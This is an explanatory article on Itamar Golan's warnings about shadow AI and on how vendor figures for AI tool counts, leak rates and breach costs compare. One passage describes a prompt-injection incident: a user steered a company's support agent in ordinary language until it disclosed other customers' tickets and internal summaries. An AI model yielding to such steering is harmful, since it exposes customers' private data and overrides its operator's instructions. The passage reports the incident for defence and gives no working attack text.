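# Itamar Golan on data leakage and shadow AI in enterprise use of language models

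## Who Itamar Golan is and what he warns about

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools or features for work without the approval or knowledge of the employer's IT or security staff. *What is shadow AI?* (Krantz, Jonker and McGrath, 2024), an explainer for IBM, gives the common example of an employee who uses ChatGPT to edit text or analyse data without authorisation. Itamar Golan co-founded Prompt Security, a company that sells software for monitoring and controlling how employees use AI, and he has warned about shadow AI for several years. He says that employers see only a small part of it, that it leaks confidential company data, and that banning it makes the problem worse.

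The term *shadow AI* is modelled on *shadow IT*, which means programs that staff use without the IT department's vetting. TechRadar's *Watch out* lists online file converters, WhatsApp and personal Dropbox accounts as typical cases, and explains that people use them because they are easy and convenient. People use AI tools for the same reasons, but the data leaves the company in a different way. When someone uploads a file to a personal Dropbox account, security software can look for its name, its type and perhaps a confidentiality label. A prompt, meaning the text or files a user sends to a chatbot, often contains typed or pasted text, such as forty lines of source code or a customer's complaint that includes the customer's name. A security officer who watches for spreadsheets leaving the company will miss ten rows copied from a spreadsheet into a prompt.

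AI also turns up inside products that the employer has already approved. Cloud Security Alliance's *What AI Risks Are Hiding in Your Apps?* calls the "AI" button in everyday software, such as customer databases and design tools, the new front line. A company may have approved its design tool two years ago, before the vendor added a feature that passes the user's work to a language model. Nobody at the company has reviewed that feature, and it doesn't show up in a list of installed programs. Golan describes this as "an ever-growing wave of features launched outside IT's oversight". Any estimate of how much shadow AI a company has depends on whether it counts such features or only separate tools.

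### From Orca Security to Prompt Security

Golan began as a data scientist, with a thesis on transformers, the neural-network design on which today's language models rest. He worked at the security companies Check Point and Orca Security. At Orca, which sells security software for cloud systems, he was head of data science and Lior Drihem, later his co-founder, was director of innovation. Dark Reading names the two as the writers of Orca's announcement of a feature built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which told customers how to fix the faults that Orca had found. (Golan recalls using GPT-2 as well.)

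Orca Security's *Remediating Cloud Risks Using GPT3* described a pipeline that took in a security alert along with the systems it affected, the ways an attacker could get in and the potential damage. Orca's software processed this information and sent it to GPT-3, which wrote repair instructions. An engineer could carry these out from the command line or in the console, or attach them to a ticket for a colleague.

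The feature sent these alerts, which describe a customer's weak spots, to another company's model, so Orca filtered the input to give GPT-3 only what it needed. For a later version built on GPT-4, Golan, Drihem and Galea promised in *How To Use ChatGPT & AI in Multi-Cloud Security* to make requests anonymous and mask any sensitive information. Golan was already working with a form of what his own company would later sell, which is redaction, the removal or replacement of sensitive parts of a prompt before it reaches the model.

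The project persuaded him that any application with GPT-like abilities would be open to new kinds of attack, he said in an early 2024 interview, Pulse 2.0's *Prompt Security*. After talking to dozens of AI and security practitioners, he and Drihem founded Prompt Security in August 2023. It raised $23 million in two rounds. Okta, which sells login and identity software, was among the investors. In Okta's *Founders in Focus*, Golan described the product's two parts. For employees, a browser plug-in or a small program on the laptop records who sent which prompt to which tool and when, and the employer decides whether the software should log, alter or block a prompt that breaks its rules. For applications a company builds itself, such as a customer chatbot, the software inspects traffic to and from the model, much as a firewall does.

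Golan also contributed to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the most critical vulnerabilities in software built on large language models. The extent of his contribution is harder to establish. He says his company played a "key role", and Prompt Security's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2024) credits him with a significant role in the project, which it says was led by more than five hundred experts. OWASP's own site confirms his involvement but not its extent, quoting him as a supporter from the beginning.

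SentinelOne, a listed cybersecurity company, agreed on 5 August 2025 to buy Prompt Security. Press reports, including Calcalist's *SentinelOne announces Prompt Security acquisition, expands into GenAI security*, put the price at about $250 million, an estimate still circulating that November. SentinelOne's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives a lower figure of approximately $180 million in cash and shares, paid when the deal closed on 5 September. Golan appears to have stayed on. SC Media's *Itamar Golan*, an undated profile, lists him as chief executive of Prompt Security under SentinelOne's ownership. In December 2026 the page for *PromptCast*, the Prompt Security podcast he hosts, still gave him that title, though the latest episode there dated from March.

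### Four claims

Golan made the core of his case in February 2025, in an interview for VentureBeat's *Shadow AI* (2025). It comes down to four claims.

Golan says that AI use is wider than managers think. His example is a New York financial firm where a ten-day audit found several times as many AI tools as the head of security had guessed. In a later interview that VentureBeat published in November 2025, he said the turning point for many customers came when they expected to find ChatGPT and discovered dozens of other services that nobody in IT was managing.

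He also believes that employees mean no harm. He compares shadow AI to doping in the Tour de France, saying that people want an advantage and do not see the later consequences. The comparison explains the pressure well, since a rider who believes that others are doping feels he has to dope to keep up, and an employee whose colleagues finish their reports in half the time is in a similar position. It explains ignorance less well, because cyclists who dope know that they are breaking a rule, and many employees seem to know it too. VentureBeat's *Shadow AI* cites a survey by the software company Software AG in which 46% said they would not give up their AI tools even if their employer prohibited them. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily* reports a finding by the security firm UpGuard that nearly 90% of security professionals, who are best placed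 to know the consequences, use unapproved AI tools at work. This does not show malice, but if people break the rule knowingly, explaining the risk to them will change less than Golan's wording implies.

Golan's third claim is that companies cannot recover data given to some AI tools. Source code or financial data that an employee pastes into such a tool "effectively lives inside that model", Golan says. This happens when a provider trains on inputs, meaning that it uses customers' prompts to train later versions of its models. A company can ask the provider to delete a stored document, but there is no comparably simple way to delete what a model has learned from it. The claim does not apply to tools whose providers store prompts for a while but never train on them, so its importance depends on how many tools do train on inputs. Golan estimates that around 40% of AI apps do so by default.

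Finally, VentureBeat reports Golan's view that blanket bans never work and lead to still more shadow AI. The reasoning is that a ban removes the tool but not the need for it. Communications of the ACM's *The Real Significant Threat of Shadow AI* gives the example of a software developer who has a question, has no tool from the employer for answering it, and uses a phone to look it up on an unapproved AI site. However, one of Golan's own stories fits poorly with "never". He told Pulse 2.0 about a large company that "effectively blocked any use of GenAI" before it installed his product, and then became markedly more productive. If the block worked, the company lost the benefits of AI but did not have the secret use that Golan predicts. He does not say whether anyone got around the block.

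Golan's four claims support one another and point to a particular remedy. If a company cannot get its data back, and a ban only drives staff to other tools, it has to protect the data before a prompt leaves while still letting the prompt through. Prompt Security sells software that does this by finding the tools in use and removing the sensitive parts of prompts. Someone could accept all four claims and still start with a different remedy. Vineet Arora, chief technology officer of the IT company WinWire, whom VentureBeat interviewed alongside Golan, advises his customers to offer staff business versions of the popular tools, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, with clear guidelines for their use.

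### From warning to "safe enabler"

Golan's message changed as his audience learned more. When Prompt Security came out of stealth with its first $5 million, SecurityWeek quoted him as saying that "Generative AI is rapidly infiltrating enterprises". He later told VentureBeat that he was educating the market then, because many chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security, had not yet grasped that AI use went beyond a few employees with ChatGPT. Once they had, the pitch changed from "this is happening" to "here's how you stay ahead". By the time of the sale, the company presented itself as a "safe enabler" that let employees use AI while their employer monitored that use and set the rules.

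This sequence is slightly simplified. In the Pulse 2.0 interview, given soon after the launch, Golan already described the company's goal as enabling innovation safely. Later, he no longer needed to open with the warning. The later message also makes better business sense for a vendor. Golan says that use "exploded responsibly" once customers treated AI as a managed channel, and more prompts mean more demand for a product that inspects them.

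When VentureBeat asked Golan about the most serious incident he had encountered, he described one that did not involve shadow AI. A large company in a highly regulated industry had launched an AI agent to answer customers' support questions. The company tested its systems regularly and had the standard defences in place. Within weeks, a user with no technical skills found that they could get the agent to disclose other customers' support tickets and internal case summaries by carefully steering the conversation in ordinary language. Text like this, which causes a model to act against its operator's instructions, is called prompt injection.

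This leak differed from the shadow AI that Golan also warns about, in which an employee sends the company's data to a tool the company does not control. Here an outsider extracted data from a tool the company ran itself, so redacting employees' prompts would not have prevented it. Preventing it would have required keeping other customers' records out of the agent's reach or checking the agent's answers before the user saw them.

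Golan says the incident pushed Prompt Security to put more into protecting applications. The company sped up work on detecting prompt injection and on stopping one customer's data from reaching another, and its sales talks began to cover the risks of customer-facing AI as well as employees' habits. He adds that the incident validated the original approach, which is fair, since the idea for the company came from a worry about applications. He does not name the company involved or give the date, so outsiders cannot check the story.

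### The evidence of a seller

Golan's public record consists of interviews, company posts and figures from his own product, so nearly all of it comes from someone with a commercial interest in the conclusion. He is open about his strategy, and told VentureBeat that he chose to "build a category, not a feature" because this allowed the company "to create a budget instead of fighting for it". A vendor creates a budget by convincing buyers that they have a problem they are not yet paying to solve, so Golan's warnings were largely also his sales pitch. On the day of the sale, Golan (2025) wrote in *Prompt Security + SentinelOne* that the company had "pioneered and led a new category". SentinelOne now shares his commercial interest. Calcalist's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*, from August 2026, reports that SentinelOne's chief executive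 calls Prompt Security the fastest-growing of its platform offerings.

Golan may still be right, and as a seller of monitoring software he sees things that academics and journalists do not. But the interviews provide less evidence than one might expect from their number. Okta had invested in the company he headed when it interviewed him. VentureBeat printed his account of the New York audit without naming the firm, and SC Media's *Shadow AI emerges as growing new security concern* then summarised VentureBeat's article, so the two articles count as only one source for the audit.

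The product's telemetry, meaning usage records that installed software collects automatically, deserves more attention because it captures what employees did rather than what they admit to in a survey. By early 2024 Prompt Security's software was running on thousands of devices and inspecting millions of prompts a month, and by August 2025 the company had dozens of large customers. Those customers had sought out a product that monitors AI use, so they are not a random sample and probably used AI more, or worried about it more, than most companies. Prompt Security also decides what counts as an AI application and which prompts count as policy violations. Its figures still circulate outside the company. Prompt Security points to a Newsweek report on the number of "quiet" AI applications that the average health system audit finds, but that number came from Prompt Security's own data and so describes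 the health systems that its software had examined.

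## Finding out which AI tools employees use

An employer that wants to know which AI tools its staff use can start with records it already keeps. Golan and Arora advise customers to begin with proxy logs, network monitoring and software inventories, according to VentureBeat. A proxy is a server that passes on the staff's web traffic, and its log records the time, device and site address of each connection. A security officer compares those addresses with a list of known AI services, and the matches form a first inventory. Arora also recommends checking purchase requests, which can reveal subscriptions a department paid for from its own budget.

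This comparison finds only the services on the list, so vendors compete on how many they have catalogued. At its launch in January 2024, Prompt Security said it recognised AI tools by usage patterns, which should help detect services too new to be on any list.

Network logs show that someone visited ChatGPT but usually not what they typed, because browsers encrypt the traffic. VentureBeat's *CISO dodges bullet protecting $8.8 trillion from shadow AI* explains that network security services such as Netskope and Zscaler have to rely on traffic patterns and metadata unless the company has set its proxy to decrypt the traffic. It is also hard to tell from the logs whether an employee is using a company or personal ChatGPT account, since both connect to the same address.

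A browser extension avoids this problem because it reads the page before the browser encrypts anything. Golan told Okta that his product also connects to the customer's login system to identify the user's department. But an extension works only in the browsers that have it. Sam Evans, head of security at the investment software company Clearwater Analytics, told VentureBeat that he needed to control which browsers his staff could run, because otherwise anyone could download Opera and bypass the controls.

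A software inventory, which lists the programs installed on each machine, is less useful for finding AI tools than it was for finding shadow IT. According to the market research firm IDC (2025), most AI tools run in a web browser or as a phone app and don't need their own program on the computer.

### What lies outside the browser

Some AI tools run outside the browser, and each kind requires a different search. Prompt Security's *Shadow AI at Scale* (2026) lists code assistants inside programmers' editors, desktop applications, AI features in subscription software, systems the company built itself, and services connected through MCP servers, which are programs that connect an AI model to outside data or tools through the Model Context Protocol.

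For editors and desktop applications, the employer needs an endpoint agent, a small program that runs on the laptop. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026) presents the security company Bitdefender's agent, which lists the AI assistants, MCP servers and local runtimes on Windows machines. A local runtime runs a model on the laptop, so prompts need not cross the network and a proxy log may show nothing after the model is downloaded. According to SC Media's *Shadow AI Epidemic*, a podcast segment that also promotes a competing product, older endpoint security overlooks software that isn't a conventional program file, such as browser extensions.

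Public counts of MCP servers don't show how many are running at a typical company. Prompt Security says that it scans 12,304 public servers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and VentureBeat mentioned more than 13,000 known servers in its November 2025 interview with Golan. Both are counts of servers that a developer could install.

AI features inside approved software are even harder to find. Jason Adams, who directs data and analytics strategy at UC Davis Health, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How health systems are tackling the rise of 'shadow AI'*) that even the people who request a piece of software often don't know it contains AI. Employees can also bring in AI by adding a meeting assistant and clicking "Allow" when it asks for access to a calendar or files, as *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) describes. An administrator can find that assistant by reviewing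 the permissions staff have granted. A feature that a vendor switched on without announcing it may leave no such record, in which case the company has to ask the vendor.

Personal devices are the largest gap, and none of these methods closes it. Cloud Wars reports that Kirstie Tiernan, a board member at the accounting firm BDO, recalled a client meeting to which many employees had brought two laptops, one from the company and one of their own for AI tools. The employer has no software on the second laptop. If that laptop connects through a phone, the employer has no network logs either and can only ask employees what they use. A count from company machines is therefore a minimum for the number of tools used, and it gives little information about how much anyone used them.

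### The New York audit

At the New York financial firm in Golan's example, the head of security believed staff were using fewer than 10 AI tools. The audit found 65 unauthorised ones, most of them without a formal licence.

The story shows that a security chief in a regulated industry can be wrong by a factor of more than six, but not how often this happens, since a seller with dozens of customers will naturally tell the most striking story. Golan's account, as VentureBeat reports it, leaves out the size of the firm, the method of the audit and what counted as a tool. If the auditors included every AI site opened in those ten days, a single visit by one analyst would have counted as much as a service that a whole department relied on.

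Some other evidence suggests that employers are poorly placed to guess which AI tools their employees use. In a survey by the network company Cato Networks, 69% of respondents said they had no system for monitoring AI adoption, according to BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage shadow AI*. Cato also sells such monitoring, but the figure is at least based on what customers admitted.

The New York firm's total of 65 was close to the average that Prompt Security had reported. Prompt Security (2024) announced in November 2024 that the average enterprise used 67 generative AI tools, and that almost 90% of them lacked proper licensing or corporate approval. That comes to about 60 unapproved tools and 7 approved ones. The security chief's guess of fewer than 10 would have been quite a good estimate of the number of tools that such a firm had approved, and perhaps that is what the chief was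 estimating.

### Prompt Security's own figures

The figure of 67 comes from a single sentence in a funding announcement, which attributes it to "customer research" and gives no sample size, period or definition of a tool. Communications of the ACM later called it a study, and SiliconANGLE's *Shadow AI: Companies struggle to control unsanctioned use of new tools* (2025) called it a survey, which suggests that somebody had questioned a sample of companies. Communications of the ACM also narrowed the 90% figure to tools that operate without official approval from IT, while the original phrase also covers tools that lack a proper licence. The original wording could therefore include a free account that a manager knows about and tolerates.

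Golan sometimes switches between the number of AI tools used at one company and the number used across all companies. In *Shadow AI creates new headaches for company IT teams* (Axios, 2025), he says security chiefs think their employees mostly use ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, but "we detect thousands of tools". The thousands are a total across the market, and the same article gives 67 for a typical company. The security chiefs could also be right about what employees mostly use, because an employee who spends nearly all her AI time in ChatGPT can still open a dozen other sites in a month.

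Golan's figures for the whole market come from early 2025, when he told VentureBeat that his company, Prompt Security, saw "50 new AI apps a day" and had catalogued over 12,000. At that rate, reaching 12,000 would take about eight months. Prompt Security had by then been selling its product for over a year and had claimed to identify thousands of tools at launch, so 50 a day must have been a recent rate. It does not seem to have lasted. *Shadow AI Visibility* (Lejserowits, 2025), a post on the company's blog, put the catalogue at more than 16,000 applications that August. That is an increase of roughly 4,000 in six months, or a little over 20 a day, whereas 50 a day would have added about 9,000. SentinelOne's figure of over 15,000 AI sites also suggests slower growth.

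This could have innocent explanations. "More than 16,000" is a lower bound, and a catalogue grows more slowly than new services arrive if the vendor removes dead services and merges duplicates. But an outsider cannot use the figure of 50 a day to predict anything. Other estimates of the growth were lower even at the time. In March 2025 SiliconANGLE reported that the number of applications might be as high as 12,000, with hundreds more each month. Golan's rate would add 1,500 a month. The same article says that WitnessAI, a competitor, had about 3,000 applications in its database.

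VentureBeat kept printing the quotation unchanged. It appeared around May 2025 in *Shadow AI is consulting's survival strategy in the gen AI era*, and again after the sale to SentinelOne, when VentureBeat attributed it to "a recent interview" although Prompt Security's own blog already had the higher total. In November VentureBeat repeated it as a quotation from earlier coverage. If the catalogue had grown by 50 a day, as the quotation said, it would have more than doubled in nine months, so the quoted total was probably out of date by November.

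The article on consulting also gave the number a different meaning, describing the 12,000 as tools found "across consulting firms globally" and using them as one input to an estimate of 74,500 shadow AI apps in that industry. Those apps were largely programs that consultants had written for themselves, and the estimate excluded ordinary use of ChatGPT in a browser, which is a large part of what Prompt Security monitors. VentureBeat then projected 150,000 to 160,000 apps by mid-2026 based on growth of 5% a month, but a year of growth at that rate gives about 134,000.

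The telemetry that Prompt Security published in February 2026 is more useful because it specifies a unit and a period. Organisations with 200 to 1,000 employees visited an average of 45 distinct AI websites a month, and those with 1,000 to 5,000 employees visited 72. The post does not give the number of organisations or how many of the sites they had approved. If we use the midpoint of each range, 600 and 3,000 employees, the larger organisations have five times the staff but visit only 1.6 times as many sites. The likely reason is that most additional employees use services that a colleague already uses.

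This is more reassuring for security officers than the headline figure, because a firm that doubles its staff will not have to review twice as many tools. The burden is heaviest at small firms, where a security team of two or three people may face a list more than half as long as a big company's. The 72 sites are also less than half of one per cent of the 16,000 applications in the catalogue, so very little of the market's growth affects any one employer.

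### Why other vendors' counts differ

Several other security software companies have published averages. *How Many AI Tools Are Employees Using?* (2025) gives Harmonic Security's, and *GenAI's Impact* (2025) gives those of Palo Alto Networks, a network security company. Adebayo reports the averages from Reco, which tracks AI tools and agents in business software.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Figure | Basis |
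|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Security | November 2024 | Generative AI tools per enterprise | 67 | Customers, number not given |
| Harmonic Security | April 2025 | AI applications per company, without phones or direct connections by software | 254 | 8,000 users, first quarter of 2025 |
| Palo Alto Networks | June 2025 | Generative AI applications per organisation | About 66 | Over 7,000 customers |
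| Prompt Security | February 2026 | AI websites per month, browser only | 45 or 72, by size of firm | Customers, number not given |
| Adebayo, on Reco | September 2026 | Unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small firms | 414 | Reco's telemetry |

Harmonic's average is almost four times that of Palo Alto Networks, although the two firms published within two months of each other. Different definitions of a tool probably explain much of the gap. Harmonic Security first calls its 254 tools "distinct AI applications" and later "AI-enabled apps", which could include any design program or note-taking service with an AI button. Palo Alto Networks counts generative AI applications, which sounds narrower, though its summary does not define the term either. The definition can change a total greatly. VentureBeat heard that a typical manager in charge of sales and price forecasts has 22 customised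 bots in ChatGPT, which could be counted as one tool or 22.

Harmonic's sample also suggests that people rarely use most of the applications on such a list. It covered about 176,000 prompts from 8,000 users over three months. If those were all the prompts these users sent, each sent 22 on average, or fewer than two a week. The average company had 254 applications, so many of them must have received only a handful of prompts.

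Reco's figure of 414 unsanctioned tools is a rate per 1,000 employees, so a firm with 100 employees would have about 41. A company of 5,000 would have over 2,000, which is implausible if tools per employee fall with company size as steeply as they do in Prompt Security's data. Reco also found from its telemetry that 80% of AI tools were outside IT's oversight, not far from Prompt Security's 90%, but the two companies may define approved tools differently.

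The customers also differ, since many of Palo Alto Networks' presumably came for general network security rather than, like Prompt Security's, for AI monitoring. Palo Alto Networks' sample also covers by far the most organisations. For both reasons, its average of 66 is the best available support for Prompt Security's 67, even if the near-perfect match is partly luck. Dozens of AI tools at a typical company is a safe estimate. Palo Alto Networks is less alarmed by them, however, and rates 10% of the applications as high risk, or six or seven per organisation.

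Golan and Shannon Murphy of the security company Trend Micro disagree about whether companies need new software to find shadow AI. Murphy told Axios that AI applications "are really just cloud applications" and that tools for monitoring them already exist. Golan told VentureBeat that simple filtering by web address would not suffice. Murphy seems to be mostly right about listing the AI tools employees use, since a network security company counted almost the same number as the specialist. Golan has the better case when an employer wants to know which account an employee used and what was in the prompt.

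## Estimating how much sensitive data leaks and what happens to it

An employer has to look at employees' prompts to learn how much confidential data they put into AI tools, because a list of the tools doesn't show this. In the February 2026 post that gave its counts of AI websites, Prompt Security also reported that 1.6% of prompts violate a rule about AI use, most often by containing sensitive data.

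The company illustrates this 1.6% rate with a firm of 100 people who each write 10 prompts a day, and says the firm would have 180 violations a day. The correct figure is 16, because the firm would produce 1,000 prompts a day.

Sixteen violations a day is still about 4,000 in a working year, or roughly one every six working days for each employee. One security officer could read 16 flagged prompts in a morning, though, but not 180. Ten prompts per person per day is also probably a high estimate. At that rate the firm of 100 would send about 21,000 prompts a month, while the whole staff of a typical customer of the network security company Netskope sent about 18,000 a month in 2025. If employees each wrote two prompts a day, the firm would have about three violations a day.

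The harm also depends on what the violations contain. Prompt Security's examples range from email addresses to API keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach a service. A leaked key can let a stranger into a company's systems the same day, whereas a customer's email address in a draft reply usually does little harm. Prompt Security doesn't say how many violations are of each kind.

It also doesn't give the number of prompts behind the rate, the period they cover, or the rules its customers set. A prompt that names a client might be a violation at a bank but not at a marketing agency. The missing error rate could matter even more. If the software wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless prompts, it would raise about 10 false alarms in every 1,000 prompts, and only about 6 of the 16 reported violations would be real. Any violations the software missed would make the true rate higher.

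### Other firms' leak rates

Harmonic Security has published higher rates than Prompt Security, although its rates have fallen. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that 8.5% of the prompts in Harmonic's sample from late 2024 could expose sensitive data. SecurityWeek's *The Shadow AI Surge* gives 6.7% for Harmonic's sample of 176,000 prompts from early 2025. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) gives 4.4% for April to June 2025. Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) counts 579,113 cases of sensitive data in about 22.5 million prompts and file uploads from all of 2025, or 2.6%.

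The spring sample covered 300 tools and the full-year data covered 665, so the lower full-year rate doesn't show that employees became three times as careful. The 665 included translation and design tools, which people use often but rarely give sensitive data. Those two groups received about 28% of the year's prompts but only 2% of the sensitive cases. Without them, the rate for the year rises from 2.6% to about 3.5%. A vendor can therefore get a lower rate by monitoring more harmless uses of AI, and Prompt Security doesn't say which tools its 1.6% covers.

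Uploaded files are much more likely than typed prompts to contain sensitive data. In Harmonic's spring sample, 22% of files did, and CIO Influence's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data* reports that this rose to 26.4% by the autumn. But people write far more prompts than they upload files, and the spring sample contained about ten sensitive prompts for every sensitive file.

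Netskope counts incidents instead of giving a percentage. Its average customer detected 223 violations of its data policy a month, committed by 3% of the people who used AI tools. Dividing 223 by 18,000 prompts gives a rate of a little over 1%, which is close to Prompt Security's, though the comparison is rough. Netskope believes the count is too low, because half of the organisations have no enforceable data policy for AI and so detect little. The number of incidents also varies widely between organisations, and the top quarter had about 2,100 a month.

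The vendors disagree even more about what leaks. Source code made up 42% of the violations that Netskope detected, but only 10% of the sensitive data in Harmonic's early 2025 sample. Passwords, keys and other credentials were about 1% of Harmonic's cases for the year, but 48% of those detected by Nudge Security, a company that monitors business software, according to CIO Influence's *AI Adoption Research from Nudge Security*. This gap is probably due at least partly to how the data was categorized, because Nudge's published breakdown covers only credentials, financial information and health data, and leaves out source code and contracts.

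All of these rates also overstate leakage in one respect, because a detected prompt has not necessarily left the company. Harmonic's chief executive told SiliconANGLE that in most cases the customer had blocked the request or warned the user. Electronics Era describes Netskope's 223 incidents as attempts. Some of the prompts that did go through went to approved tools, whose providers the employer had agreed could hold such data. Prompt Security calls sharing sensitive data with a licensed, well-known tool "not ideal" but manageable.

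### What happens to a pasted prompt

Golan told VentureBeat that pasted data "effectively lives inside that model". This is literally true, and useful to an outsider, only if the provider stores the prompt, its terms allow training on the prompt, the provider trains on it, the model memorises the text, and someone extracts it.

An ordinary chatbot that shows users their past conversations almost certainly stores them, and this is a risk even if they are never used for training. Adeleke (2023) recounts in *Using Security Controls to Mitigate Privacy Risk When Employees Use ChatGPT* that OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 because a bug let some users see other people's chat histories. OpenAI believed the same bug might have exposed some users' names, email addresses and partial card numbers. Opting out of training would not have protected the affected users, because the leak did not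 depend on what the model had learned.

SecurityBrief UK reports Harmonic Security's warning that employees who change jobs take their personal chat histories with them, including material about contracts and deals that the employer cannot recover. The provider's location also matters. Harmonic Security's *All Organizations Now Have Employees Using China-Based AI Tools* (2026) found merger plans and source code among the data that employees at 79 organisations had sent to AI tools based in China over six months. At half of those organisations, four or fewer people used the tools, but even one user can expose sensitive data.

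Whether a provider may train on a prompt depends on the type of account as well as the product. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, the company could use what people typed into ChatGPT to improve its services unless they opted out, but it did not use text sent through its programming interface, which businesses use to build their own software. In 2025 SecurityWeek wrote that OpenAI could keep prompts from the free version of ChatGPT and train on them. In 2026 Harmonic recommended ChatGPT Enterprise to employers as a version that does not train on their data. Providers revise their terms, so an employer has to check the current ones for each plan its staff use.

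Akamai, which sells network and security services, found in 2026 that 14% of workplace AI conversations came from people who had signed in with a company address but were using a personal licence. These accounts look like company accounts to a manager, but the employer has no contract covering them.

A provider with permission to train on a prompt may not use it. It may filter out personal details or train on only a fraction of its conversations. If the text does enter the training data, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine which words it produces, rather than storing the text as a file. A model can learn passages word for word, particularly ones that recur often in its training data, but a table that an analyst pasted once may be impossible to recover from the model.

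Finally, someone has to extract the text. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* describes model inversion, an attack in which someone reconstructs sensitive training data by analysing a model's answers. Organisations report such attacks, but IBM describes attacks on an organisation's own AI models and applications, and does not show that competitors are retrieving what employees paste into ChatGPT.

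Samsung is the usual example of this danger. In March 2023, in three separate incidents, its employees gave ChatGPT measurement data from semiconductor equipment, program code and the highlights of a company meeting. The incidents show that employees of a large technology company will paste trade secrets into a chatbot. Adeleke writes that the data may have become part of ChatGPT's "learning database" and could be accessible to all users. OpenAI's terms at the time allowed training on users' chats unless they had opted out, but Adeleke gives no evidence that the model learned the text or that anybody outside Samsung obtained it from ChatGPT.

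Golan's sentence therefore presents a possible outcome as the normal one. His company is more careful in its post, where it writes that there is "no undo button" *if* the data ends up in a training dataset. But Golan is right that a company that leaks data loses control of it. OpenAI advised users in 2023 not to share sensitive information because it could not delete specific prompts from a conversation history, and a company that cannot get its data deleted has a problem whether or not a model has memorised it.

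### Does 40% of apps mean 40% of the data?

Golan's estimate that 40% of apps train on inputs by default refers to the 12,000 apps in his company's catalogue at the time, or about 4,800 apps. VentureBeat prints the figure without explaining the method behind it. Producing it would have required reading thousands of sets of terms, by hand or with software, and deciding how to classify services whose terms do not mention training.

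Even if Golan's 40% is the correct share of apps that train on inputs by default, the share of sensitive data going to those apps could be much smaller. Harmonic found that six apps received 92.6% of the sensitive data it detected in 2025: ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and the legal assistant Harvey. Out of every 1,000 sensitive prompts, 926 went to those six and 74 to all the others. Suppose that the employer has business plans that exclude training for the six main apps, and that Golan's 40% applies evenly to the prompts sent to the rest. About 30 of the 1,000 prompts, or 3%, would then go to a tool that trains on them by default. If every one of the smaller apps trained on inputs, the number would be 74, or 7.4%.

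Harmonic found that 16.9% of sensitive data went through personal free accounts with the main providers. If the terms of those accounts allow training, the accounts add 169 prompts to the 30, raising the total to about 200 in 1,000.

Harmonic's figure for the share of sensitive data in personal accounts varied during the year, so the table repeats the calculation with two other figures. Axios reported that about a quarter of sensitive prompts in the spring went through free ChatGPT alone, and CIO Influence reported 12% for all personal accounts between July and September. Each row assumes that the personal accounts allow training and that nobody has opted out.

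| Share of sensitive data in personal accounts | Prompts to smaller apps that train | Prompts through personal accounts | Total per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 12% (July to September 2025) | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 16.9% (all of 2025) | 30 | 169 | 199 |
| About 25% (April to June 2025, free ChatGPT only) | 30 | 250 | 280 |

In every row except the first, personal accounts on well-known apps contribute at least four times as much as the obscure apps. The greater exposure to training therefore probably comes from ChatGPT accounts that the company doesn't control, rather than from the thousands of tools its security officer has never heard of, which Golan's figure emphasizes. A company could avoid much of that exposure by buying business accounts and getting people to use them, as Arora recommends.

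The true share could be higher than the table suggests, because Harmonic's customers pay to monitor AI use and may be stricter than most companies. Akamai found that 47% of workplace AI conversations in 2026 ran through personal identities, with the share above 60% on ChatGPT and Claude. Those figures cover all conversations, though, and people may keep sensitive work out of their personal accounts. Company accounts dominate where the AI comes with the employer's office software, carrying 91% of conversations on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

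Netskope's records show that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share using accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. (The shares overlap because 9% of users switch between both kinds.) Over the same period, the number of people using AI tools tripled. If both figures hold for the same organisation, one that grew from 100 AI users to 300 would have seen the number on personal accounts rise from 78 to 141.

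### What a leak costs

The best-known estimates of the cost of shadow AI come from IBM's annual study of data breaches, which the research firm Ponemon Institute conducts. Reporting on the 2025 study, VentureBeat wrote that breaches involving unauthorised AI tools cost an average of $4.63 million, "nearly 16% more" than the global average of $4.44 million. Both dollar amounts are correct, but they differ by $190,000, or about 4%.

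The 16% probably comes from a different comparison in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which also divides the organisations by how much shadow AI they had. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at those with a high level and $4.07 million at those with little or none. The $670,000 gap is 16.5% of the lower figure. VentureBeat quotes the $670,000 in the sentence before, so it seems to have attached the percentage from this comparison to the dollar amounts from the other.

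In *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a web article about the study, IBM wrote that a high level of shadow AI added $670,000 to the global average cost of a breach. That would put the average for organisations with a high level of shadow AI at $5.11 million, but the study itself gives $4.74 million.

The $670,000 gap also doesn't show that shadow AI caused the extra cost. Companies with a lot of it may be larger, or worse at security in general. IBM found an even wider gap, of $740,000, between organisations with high and low complexity in their security systems, and the same companies could easily have had both problems. When IBM estimated the effect of 30 factors separately, shadow AI added about $200,000 to the cost of a breach, and adopting AI tools in general added $194,000.

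These averages can't be used to estimate the cost of a single pasted prompt. The study included only organisations that had suffered breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. Its costs include investigators, letters to customers and lost business, most of which never arise when an employee pastes a paragraph of a contract into a chatbot. Multiplying $4.63 million by the 4,000 violations a year at the imaginary firm of 100 people would give an implausible annual loss of $18.5 billion.

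Shadow AI looks more expensive in the 2026 edition. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, across 602 organisations. The average for incidents involving shadow AI was $5.39 million, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The difference has doubled to 8%, but is still half of VentureBeat's figure. The share of breached organisations reporting a shadow AI incident rose from 20% to 43%. Some of that increase may come from organisations getting better at noticing shadow AI, since another 11% in the 2025 study did not know whether they had had an incident.

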